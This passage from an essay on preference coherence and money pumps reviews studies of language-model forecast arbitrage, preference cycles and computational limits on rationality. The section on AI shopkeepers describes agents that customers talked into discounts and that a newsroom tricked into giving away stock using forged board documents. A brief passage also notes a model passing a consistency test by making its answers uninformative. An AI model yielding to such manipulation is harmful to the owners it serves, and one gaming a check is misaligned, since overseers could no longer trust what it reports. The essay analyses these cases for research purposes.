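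The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain at most 0.005%. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although the differences in accuracy were small. But GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than every other model in the comparison, including much newer and more advanced ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar caution that asking for the forecasts differently might change the ranking.

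### What makes the forecasts worse

Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely to see what made its forecasts less coherent. Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as the chance that one falls while the other rises, raised a bookmaker's guaranteed profit by about 0.24 percentage points. Some increase is unsurprising, since extra questions give the bookmaker more tickets to trade and can never lower the profit. But when they kept the number of questions the same and only linked the events more closely, the profit still rose by 0.1 points for two stocks and 0.2 points for two days.

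Irrelevant remarks did more damage. The researchers added a short note to each question, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts less coherent. The worst were a remark that the user felt optimistic and an uninformed guess that "the probability is around 70%". Such notes could increase the profit tenfold. If a guess of 70% raises the probabilities of both an event and its opposite, the two will add up to more than one. An adversary can add a note like this for free, so a low score on plainly worded questions doesn't show that a model is safe from a bookmaker who chooses the wording.

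Asking all 14 questions in a single message brought the profit almost to zero, so the model could evidently produce coherent forecasts when it was given the questions together. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. A bookmaker who found a profitable set of bets could therefore expect the same bets to be profitable again.

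*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason why a larger model might still be exploitable. Suppose that half the writers in some training text assert a claim and half deny it, but those who assert it produce 60% of the formal writing on the subject and 40% of the informal writing. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% when asked formally and 40% when asked informally. A trader can ask informally and pay the model 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, then ask formally and sell the ticket back for 60 cents, keeping 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or computing power would not help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

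Dragonevskiy tested small models and found that their probabilities were nearly consistent within one question format. Across formats, or between a claim and its negation, the probabilities were inconsistent enough for a trader to guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against a simulated trader cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's answers also became uninformative. Uninformative answers are an easy way to pass the test, because a model that gives every claim and its negation 50% can't lose money on the pair. Adding a training term that rewarded well-calibrated probabilities solved this problem without reducing the model's accuracy on its task.

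### From a stake to a loss

The models in these experiments had no money at stake, and nobody could trade at the probabilities they gave. A profit of 20% per unit staked therefore does not mean that a deployed system loses 20% of its wealth, or that it loses anything. If an agent did bet, its loss would depend on how much it staked and how often.

Suppose an agent with $1,000 stakes $10 a day with a bookmaker. If the bookmaker can guarantee itself a profit of 0.2% of each stake, the agent loses two cents a day, or about $7 over a year. At 20%, it loses $2 a day, or $730 over a year. The agent's leak rate, as a share of its $1,000, is therefore about 0.7% a year in the first case and 73% in the second. It would be zero if the agent never placed a bet.

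Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, derive a limit that does apply to wealth. It concerns agents that update their beliefs inconsistently, so that the probability they give today differs from the average of the probabilities they expect to give after seeing new evidence. The largest share of its starting wealth that such an agent can be sure to lose over one update is

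D / (1 + D)

where D is the largest gap, over all events, between today's probability and the expected later one. The formula assumes that the agent accepts every bet it considers fair, within a limit on what it can owe.

Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance of rain at 50%. It assigns equal probability to a high and a low barometer reading, and will move to 40% after a high reading and 80% after a low one. Its later forecast will average 60%, so D is 0.10. A trader buys a $1 rain ticket from the system for 50 cents, then sells it back after the reading for 40 or 80 cents. The trader also makes an even-odds side bet of 20 cents that the reading will be high. The trader ends up with 60 cents in either case, a profit of 10 cents per ticket. By the formula, a trader could be sure of taking at most 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9%, of the system's wealth in this way. Since D can't exceed 1, a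 trader can never be sure of taking more than half of an agent's wealth from a single update.

The size of a system's D depends partly on what help it has. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models revise their beliefs, using games of Twenty Questions and invented worlds where the models had to classify proteins from experimental results. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but they improved drastically when they could reason step by step and run code. In the protein worlds, where the right answer follows from the given probabilities, reasoning models calculated it exactly. This is good evidence that capability can reduce incoherence, at least when a system recognizes a probability problem and works it out. It may not do so when a user asks for a quick forecast.

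### Do more capable models have fewer preference cycles?

The most direct test of preferences is to look for the pizza diner's mistake. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, asking each question several times and in both orders, then checked randomly drawn sets of three outcomes for preferences that went in a circle. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest.

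A single utility function also predicted more of the choices made by more capable models, and the value they gave a gamble came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These choices had no consequences for the models, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two Quora questions and then had to answer it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work on it. More capable models again had fewer cycles on the Quora questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate.

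Part of this improvement has little to do with values. Many of the weaker models tended to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it was. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest bias, favoring the first professional task by odds of about 257 to 1. Choosing by position produces accidental cycles when the order of the options varies. After Wang and colleagues excluded the models with strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on the professional tasks, which could easily be chance. They prefer the results that include all the models, since an agent with a position bias is incoherent whatever the cause. Someone who controls the order of the options can also exploit the bias by putting the option that is more profitable for them in the favored position.

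A low rate of cycles also leaves an adversary many to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a rate of even 0.1% would mean around 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one. But in people, cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value, which nobody would pay much to swap. If the same is true of language models, a trader would earn little from most of their remaining cycles, though none of these experiments charged the models for a swap.

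In one respect, the larger models looked less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. A model that discounts the future by the same percentage every month will keep to its plans. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve much better than a constant rate. Its discount rate was high for short delays and lower for long ones, and this pattern was clearer in larger models. People with such preferences often abandon their plans, as Naif did. It's unclear whether a language model would do so, because the researchers didn't offer the same model the choice again later.

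### Inconsistencies that a search for cycles misses

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences survive small changes to the options. Suppose a model would rather save a rare frog from extinction than build a new concert hall, and would rather save the frog and restore its pond than save the frog alone. It should then also prefer saving the frog and restoring the pond to building the concert hall. If it picks the concert hall instead, its preferences are circular, but a test that never included the pond could not reveal this.

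The researchers took 100 of the outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote three worse and three better variants of each, making a seven-step ladder. They had models choose between every step and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. Against the same unrelated outcome, a coherent model should choose a better step at least as often as a worse one. On average across 16 setups, the models did this along the whole ladder in only 59.5% of cases. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97% of the time, so they could tell which steps were better.

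This test is very strict. A model fails if it chooses the fourth step over the concert hall in all 20 trials and the fifth step in 19, although no trader could exploit that difference. To create a cycle, a dip has to be large enough to reverse the model's usual choice. Ajayi and colleagues report how often any dip occurred, so their failure rate of about 40% is an upper limit on how often a ladder and an unrelated outcome formed a cycle of this kind.

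Even so, every model took the same strict test, and capability did not predict the results well. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80%, but GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 59%, slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. The mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 beat the full-sized one both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped more reliably, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 from 25% to 58%, although it made one other model worse. Across subjects, the models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which the people who wrote their training text disagree.

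A model can also rank options consistently but value them inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a traveler or tenant wanted and asked for dollar values in two ways. Suppose a model answers that the traveler would pay up to $500 for one flight and $400 for another. If both flights cost $350, the price of the better one could rise by $100 before the traveler stopped preferring it. The researchers also asked for that difference directly and checked whether the two answers matched.

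A model's answers often didn't fit a single set of dollar values. Even with the best-fitting set, the typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In one to six of its 48 comparisons, each model clearly favored different offers depending on which of the two ways it was asked. This resembles people's preference reversals with lottery tickets. If a shopping assistant worked like this, a seller could profit at the customer's expense by steering it toward one kind of question.

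The evidence on capability is mixed here too. On hotels, the three leading commercial models had errors of 19–20%, compared with 23–45% for the three open ones. But Claude Opus 4.8 also had the most reversals, with six. The hotel test involved only three rooms. It also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether a human assistant would do better.

### One ranking with noise, or several rankings?

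When a model's choices form a cycle, the simplest explanation is that it has one ranking and sometimes makes a random mistake. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it follows a single ranking with random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking than either other pair.

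All seven models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. In one set of dilemmas, a model had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves like the three company directors voting on a factory site, in that it has several consistent rankings and uses one or another of them for each answer. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted choices it had not seen at least as well as a model with one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and on a factual task about radioactive half-lives. The number of rankings needed varied widely. For the car dilemmas, it was one for Gemma 4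 31B, nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and between two and three for a large group of people.

Several rankings don't always reflect several sets of values, because a model can also be confused about a fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, Denver was 41st in its main ranking and third in two others. The researchers also acknowledge that some kinds of correlated noise could look like multiple rankings, and that nobody has yet found the separate rankings inside a model.

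These results are compatible with the low rates of cycles in large models. If the model in the example picked A over C only 70% of the time, it would break the rule but still usually prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with no cycle. The search for cycles tests whether a model's usual choices contradict one another, and more capable models clearly do better on it. The stricter tests also detect contradictions in how often or how strongly a model prefers something, and there the advantage of more capable models is smaller and less reliable.

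### Random errors are a different problem

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word "incoherence" in another sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different every time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. The error is all bias if the model gives the same wrong answer to a question on every attempt, and all variance if its answers are scattered around the right one.

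Variance has little to do with preference cycles. A diner who always accepts the same three pizza swaps is predictable, so his choices have no variance, but the waiter can still collect a penny every round. A chess program that blunders at random has high variance, even though its only goal is to win. Unpredictability can even protect an agent from a money pump, because a trader who can't tell whether the agent will accept the next swap may be left with goods he can't trade away.

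Hägele and colleagues gave models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more erratic, with little difference in accuracy.

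The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance's share of the error stayed level or rose. That share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic overall. If bias falls from 20 points of error to 2 and variance falls from 20 to 8, variance's share goes up from 50% to 80%. In a toy problem, researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimization program, and the larger models reduced bias faster than variance. They appeared to learn the right goal before they learned to pursue it steadily.

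Random errors are also easier to fix. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number, so ten attempts left about a tenth of it. Averaging barely improved the stock forecasts, because the model contradicted itself in the same way each time. It is also harder for an agent acting in the world, which usually can't undo a purchase and try again.

### When AI agents handle money

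In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and sometimes free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it hadn't checked the price.

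Most of these losses could have happened even if the shop's preferences were consistent. An agent that wanted only profit could make the same mistakes if it believed a discount would win loyal customers or didn't know what the cubes had cost. An agent that also cared about pleasing people might have given the goods away deliberately.

One episode looks more like real inconsistency. The model offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up almost all its customers. When an employee pointed out the problem, the model agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. This is closer to Naif's changes of mind than to the pizza diner's cycle, because the customers kept asking for discounts until they got them.

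A second phase, later in 2025, used newer models, better cost-tracking tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the system in its newsroom that year, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from a supposed board of directors, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

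These trials had few customers, many of whom were trying to break the system for fun, so they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary business would lose. They do show that an agent dealing with the public can have a high chance of meeting an adversary, and that the adversary will probably try persuasion before looking for a preference cycle. The newsroom shop needed a way to check with the real owners before cutting its prices to zero. Consistent preferences would not have protected it from the forged documents.

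## What does inconsistency waste when nobody exploits it, and what would removing it cost?

Even if it never meets a trader, an inconsistent agent can undo its own work, waste time arguing with itself, or pay far more for something in one place than in another. In one respect these losses are worse than a money pump. The waiter who pumps the pizza diner gains a penny, but as Arbital points out, nobody gains the hour an agent wastes going in circles.

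### Undoing one's own work

Suppose a city's business office spends $2 million a year on free parking to bring drivers downtown, and its transport office spends $1.5 million on a campaign to keep them out. If each dollar spent on the campaign cancels the effect of a dollar spent on parking, the city gets the effect of only $500,000 of parking and wastes the other $3 million it spent. An agent that pays for two opposing efforts that cancel dollar for dollar in this way wastes twice the smaller sum.

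Few real cases are this clear-cut. The parking may please shopkeepers and the campaign may get people walking, so a city that values both effects could sensibly pay for both. A driver who uses the accelerator and the brake on the same trip isn't inconsistent either. Opposing efforts are wasteful only if doing less of each would have served the agent's values better overall.

### Time lost to inner conflict

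Psychologists call it goal conflict when pursuing one goal gets in the way of another. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?* gives the example of university students who want good results, new friends and a part-time job, but don't have time for all three.

These students may be coherent, since any agent with several values and limited time has to give up some of one thing for another. Inconsistency also makes an agent decide the same trade-off over and over. An incoherent student may spend part of every evening changing plans, instead of settling how many evenings to study and going out on the others. Losing 20 minutes a day would take about 120 hours a year, or 2% of a person's waking time. That would be twice the leak rate of roughly 1% inferred from the American grocery records.

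Nobody has measured that figure directly, and the research on goal conflict is only loosely related to it. *The Take Control Course*, an article about a group therapy, reports that many studies link goal conflict with depression and anxiety, though a minority did not find a link. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?*, which compares people who seek pleasure with people who seek meaning, found no significant effect of goal conflict on life satisfaction. Gorges and Grund (2017), in *Aiming at a Moving Target*, reviewed 30 years of such research and found it scattered, with widely varying methods and terms that make the results hard to combine.

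It is also unclear what causes what. Depression could make a person's goals seem incompatible, and a shortage of money could produce both the conflict and the depression. Comparing the same person on different days removes some of these problems. *Successful negotiation of goal conflict between romantic partners predicts better goal outcomes* did this with couples during the pandemic. People rated their progress 1.6 points lower for each extra point of conflict they perceived that day, against an average of about 65. But that conflict was between two people rather than within one, and a bad day could still have worsened both ratings. The evidence gives some reason to think that conflict is unpleasant and slows people down, but it doesn't show how much of this comes from inconsistency and how much from having too little time.

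### Paying different prices for the same thing

The third loss is easier to calculate. Suppose an agency has two departments that save lives, each with a budget of 10,000 units. Department A saves one life for every 10 units and Department B saves one for every 1,000, so together they save 1,010 lives. If the agency moves 1,000 units from B to A, it saves one fewer life in B and 100 more in A, a net gain of 99 lives at no extra cost. To prefer this result, the agency only has to care equally about lives in both departments. It doesn't have to decide what a life is worth in money.

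The gain lasts only while A still has cheap ways to save lives. If A can save just 50 more people at 10 units each before its price jumps to 1,000, the agency should move 500 units and stop. It then gains 50 lives and loses, on average, half a life, an improvement of about 5%. Even with a hundredfold difference in price, the size of the loss depends on how many cheap opportunities the agency is missing. The agency has divided its money well when the last unit spent in each department saves the same number of lives.

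Agents often miss such opportunities because they make related decisions separately. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tested this in experiments where participants could do better by considering linked choices together. Depending on the experiment, 68–78% made each choice separately, and only 6–13% considered the choices jointly.

The best-known attempt to measure the loss across a whole country is a 1996 study by Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. It used data from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), in which Tengs and colleagues collected the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on arsenic. National figures were available for 185 of them.

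Tengs described the results in a 1997 report for NCPA, a think tank. Screening and treating Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, heart transplants cost $158,000, and radiation controls at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 from the phosphorus plants to the screening would have given the children a total of 192 more years of life, at a loss of about three days of life at the plants.

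The 185 programs cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective programs would have saved 1,230,000 years. If the United States were a single agent that cared only about years of life, it would have been losing about half the years its money could have saved.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling 2002) gives several reasons to think this figure is far too high. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and 79 of those had never taken effect. Yet Tengs said the team had assumed no implementation for only 20 of the 185. Tengs and Graham must therefore have treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly or fully in place, and "moved" money that the government had never made anyone spend. Tengs replied that, according to experts the team interviewed, measures could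 be partly in place even if the government had never required them. Heinzerling doubts that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

The study also ignored every benefit except longer life, as Tengs acknowledged. A rule that is expensive per life saved may also prevent illness or protect rivers. Some of the apparent waste is therefore money well spent, unless the government has already made saving lives its single goal.

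Also, no single agent could have moved all the money, because it belonged to hospitals, companies and many public agencies. Heinzerling reports that less than 2% of the possible gain could have come from the Environmental Protection Agency rearranging its own spending. Each organization probably lost much less through its own choices than the national total suggests.

Still, an agent with price differences as large as these can reduce them without knowing its own values precisely. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, compared 57 life-saving programs and also found striking differences in cost. Within a broad range, the dollar value they put on preventing a death usually didn't change which policies looked worthwhile. An agency that can't decide whether a year of life is worth $50,000 or $200,000 can still tell that it should spend $236 to save one but not $5.4 million.

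### Better choices that go in circles

Finding bad exchange rates takes information and thought. An agent that is short of both may choose better if it tolerates some inconsistency, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. Thorstad imagines someone choosing among three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
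| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer could choose the cheaper car and compare safety only when the prices are exactly equal. This rule never produces a cycle, but the buyer would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. It is better to treat prices less than $1,000 apart as tied, and then choose the safer car if the ratings differ by more than one star.

With this second rule, the buyer prefers A to B, because A is safer and the $400 difference is too small to matter. The buyer also prefers B to C, which is less safe and only $800 cheaper. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer prefers C to A. Although the rule usually leads to better purchases, it has given the buyer circular preferences here.

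A dealer who knew the rule could charge $999 to swap C for B and another $999 to swap B for A, then refund $1,000 to swap A for C, making $998 a round. But most people buy a car every few years from a dealer who doesn't know how they decide. Offered all three cars at once, the buyer would reject A as too expensive and then choose B over C for safety. The buyer pays $800 more but avoids years of driving a one-star car, which seems well worth the risk of meeting a dealer who knows the rule.

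One could object that the buyer doesn't have to choose between these two rules. Someone who values each star at $500 can subtract the value of the stars from each price and buy the car with the lowest result, which is A. This method never produces a cycle, and it always takes safety into account. It takes a minute with three cars and two features, but with fifty cars and thirty features, the buyer would have to look up 1,500 facts and decide how much each feature is worth. Thorstad replies that considering all the available information often takes more time and effort than agents can spare, so the trade-off arises when a full comparison would be too demanding.

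An agent can also contradict itself by switching between methods. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper carefully compares two cereals, chooses the muesli, and then keeps buying it out of habit while the manufacturer gradually shrinks the box and raises the price. Eventually the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola. The last two purchases conflict because neither cereal changed between them. A shopper who made a quick decision every week based on quality alone would avoid this conflict, but would go on buying the muesli however small and expensive it became. Some of the conflicts that Echenique and colleagues found in grocery records may come from habits like this. If so, removing them would take more attention than most families want to give to comparing groceries.

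This trade-off applies to methods of thinking. Once an agent has noticed a contradiction in its probabilities, correcting it improves accuracy. Thorstad cites a mathematical result that, on many standard measures, moving contradictory probabilities toward the nearest coherent set brings them closer to the truth whatever happens. One common measure of error adds the squared distances between the probabilities and the truth, counting what happens as 1 and what doesn't as 0. The person who put the chance of heads at 60% and tails at 70% has an error of 0.65 if the coin lands heads and 0.45 if it lands tails. Lowering the probabilities to 45% and 55% cuts the error to 0.605 or 0.405. Most of the effort goes into finding the contradictions, or into thinking in a way that never creates them.

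In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad also points out that people seem to be the least coherent animals, and that "an incoherent rat is a noteworthy scientific finding." He suggests that more complex thinking creates more ways to contradict oneself. That may be true, but researchers can also ask people many more questions than rats. More capable language models had fewer preference cycles, so greater ability does not always bring more inconsistency.

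### Too many options to check

An agent with unlimited computing power could avoid these problems by considering everything. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) argues that neither people nor supercomputers can do this in most real decisions. A shopper who can take or leave each of ten goods has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible baskets, which make 523,776 pairs to compare. (The paper gives a figure of up to 102 million comparisons, but its formula counts the ways to rank ten items with ties.) Each extra good doubles the number of baskets, so forty goods make about a trillion. A typical American supermarket sells more than 40,000 goods.

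Choosing among many goods is hard when the choices affect one another, for example because bread is worth more with butter or because buying both would exceed the budget. If the value of each good didn't depend on the others and the budget were unlimited, the shopper could consider them one at a time, however many there were.

Many problems of this kind are NP-hard. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, explain that any method that always solves such a problem takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This assumes that P ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for n items, a computer that performs a billion steps a second will take about a second for 30 items, 13 days for 50, and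 36 years for 60.

Defenders of utility theory often reply that an agent doesn't have to do the calculation, only act as if it had, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that if an agent's choices always match the solution to an NP-hard problem, then something has solved that problem, whether or not the agent was aware of it. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles can quickly solve the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest network connecting a set of points, but the claims have not held up. An agent can approximate a utility maximizer without solving the whole problem, but it will then sometimes make choices that don't fit the utility function.

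Even checking for coherence can be too much work. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the example of ranking every website. The number of pairs to compare grew from 45 in 1992, when there were ten websites, to around 10¹⁸ by 2016, when there were over a billion. Checking a large network of probabilities for contradictions can also be impractical, because the problem is NP-hard.

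These results rule out perfect coherence, but they can make good decisions sound harder than they are. No one needs to rank every website. Gigerenzer also describes a presidential candidate who wants to find the shortest tour of 50 cities from about 3 × 10⁶² possible tours. The candidate can find a decent one by always going to the nearest city not yet visited. Ordinary software can even find the shortest one in seconds, because it rules out most routes without examining them. A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases, and many of the cases an agent meets are much easier.

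### When a coherent agent does worse

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves that when an agent can't be perfectly coherent, getting as close as it can can be a serious mistake. The theorem concerns agents that make many choices among gambles and care about the combined result, such as an investor who values a total income of x dollars at √x, so that each additional dollar adds less value than the last.

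We can adapt a case from Camara's proof. A machine will draw one of 100 numbered balls. Before the draw, the investor makes 98 decisions. In the first, the investor chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if ball 1 comes up and a ticket that pays $1 if ball 99 or ball 100 comes up. The second is between a ticket for ball 2 and another ticket for balls 99 and 100, and so on up to ball 98.

In each decision, the two-ball ticket is better because it is twice as likely to pay. An investor who makes each decision separately will take it every time and end up with 98 tickets that all win or lose together. This gives a 2% chance of $98 and a 98% chance of nothing, for an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. The best plan is to take one two-ball ticket and 97 single-ball tickets, which gives a 99% chance of $1 and an expected utility of 0.99.

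The investor can find this plan greedily, by going through the decisions in order and always taking the ticket that adds more to the expected utility of the tickets chosen so far. The first two-ball ticket adds 0.02 and a single-ball ticket adds 0.01, so the investor takes the two-ball ticket. A second two-ball ticket would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, so from then on the investor takes the single-ball tickets.

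The investor who makes each decision separately is coherent, because those choices maximize a utility function, though not the investor's own. The greedy rule violates the continuity axiom, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Yet Camara proves that for many objectives like this one, the greedy rule achieves at least half of the best possible expected utility, however many decisions there are.

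No coherent method can guarantee that in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Camara shows that to be coherent and fast enough, an agent has to treat most of its decisions as if they didn't affect one another. The share of the best result it can guarantee falls toward zero as the number of decisions grows. The investor who decides separately gets 20% of the best result with 100 balls, and would get 2% with 10,000.

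Camara also shows how to improve on any coherent method that runs in a reasonable time. The agent works out what that method and the greedy rule would each choose, then takes whichever choice has the higher expected utility by its true objective. This combined method violates the axioms, but it is never worse than the coherent one and is sometimes better. The coherent agent is therefore following a dominated strategy, which is what proponents of money-pump arguments criticize incoherent agents for doing.

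Like the other results on computation, the theorem is about worst cases. Suppose a method finds the best choice within a minute for 99% of problems but takes a year for the rest. A sensible agent would run it for a minute and guess if it hadn't finished. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, accepts that this may be reasonable, but replies that the agent is no longer rational in the axioms' sense, because the axioms allow no exceptions. This answers the objection but limits how much the theorem tells us about real agents, since an agent that is coherent in 99% of cases might do very well. The theorem shows that the best method that is fast enough to use may have to be inconsistent sometimes, but it doesn't show that the inconsistency must be frequent.

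Adopting a single goal would not solve this problem. The investor already has one, a higher total income, and still does better by breaking the axioms. A single goal would help with the calculations only if it were simple enough for the agent to judge each decision separately. An investor who valued the hundredth dollar as much as the first would have such a goal.

### Where to stop

An agent should start with the repairs that save the most for their cost, and stop when the next one would cost more than it saves. If E is what it spends on repairs and W(E) is the waste that remains, it should minimize

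total loss = E + W(E)

The sum of the waste and the resources spent reducing it is smallest when spending one more unit would reduce the waste by exactly one unit. Some incoherence remains at that point, but removing it would not lower the sum.

Suppose an agent with 1,000 units of resources wastes 100 of them through inconsistency, and each repair uses 5 units and halves the remaining waste. The first repair saves 50 units, the second 25, the third 12.5 and the fourth 6.25. A fifth would save only about 3 units, less than the 5 it would use, so the agent stops. It has used 20 units on repairs and still wastes 6.25, for a total loss of about 26 instead of 100. Adopting a single goal at this point could recover at most the last 6.25 units, or about 0.6% of the agent's original resources.

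Four repairs may be too many, because the agent could have put some of that effort into becoming more capable. An investor who is losing money to better-informed traders will probably gain more from an hour studying a company's accounts than from an hour reconciling their own preferences. If the agent could gain 15 units by putting 5 into learning something useful, it should make only the repairs that save more than 15. It would then stop after two, with 25 units of waste remaining.

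Agents can't calculate the stopping point exactly, because it is hard to know what a repair will save before doing most of the work. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) applies the same rule to thought in general, modeling human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. But *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews evidence that people don't decide in advance how much effort to put into a hard choice. Their effort and performance still vary with the difficulty of the problem, so they may discover how hard it is as they go. In practice, agents can look for inconsistencies where the stakes are high and the same mistake happens often.

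The inconsistency an agent leaves unrepaired should shrink as thinking takes fewer resources. If each repair in the example used half a unit instead of 5, the agent would make seven repairs and waste less than one unit. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to become more consistent as computation gets cheaper.

More computing power won't make agents fully coherent. When the work doubles with each additional item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. A more capable agent also has more beliefs and plans to reconcile. Its losses can still become very small, because a better approximation saves resources even when the agent can't compute the exact answer.

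Arbital adds that people may be unable to see the inconsistencies that remain in a very capable machine. If it goes in circles only where avoiding them would take more computation than it can manage, the circles will be too complicated for us to notice. We might then predict its behavior well by treating it as a utility maximizer, even though it still wastes some resources.

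## Which inconsistencies can be removed without giving up values?

An agent gives up no values when it corrects an inconsistency that comes from a mistake, but some inconsistencies come from values it would want to keep. At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais tested the statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility theory, on choices between gambles. The best-known version of the test has two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

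Many people take the certain million in the first part and the chance of $5 million in the second. This violates independence, because in each part 89% of the probability leads to the same result whichever option one takes ($1 million in the first part, nothing in the second). Under independence, that shared result shouldn't affect the choice. Savage violated independence too when Allais questioned him, but after thinking it over he reversed one of his choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought such choices were reasonable.

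### Showing people their own contradictions

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) had 29 people answer a version of Allais's problem, read an argument for the opposite behavior, and choose again. Few changed their choices, and violating independence remained the most common pattern.

The sample was small and no money was at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent studies that reached the same result. In one, 147 people made choices for real money. Of the 60 who had violated independence, 32 stopped after reading the case for it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it began to violate it after reading the case against it.

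Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms as simple pictures. For each axiom, participants could have a later choice determined by it or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to use the axiom. Only about 10% did so for reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", so people weren't just accepting any rule they were offered.

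The participants then chose among lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had selected these lotteries because they often lead people to violate the axioms. People who had picked an axiom broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between an axiom they had picked and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

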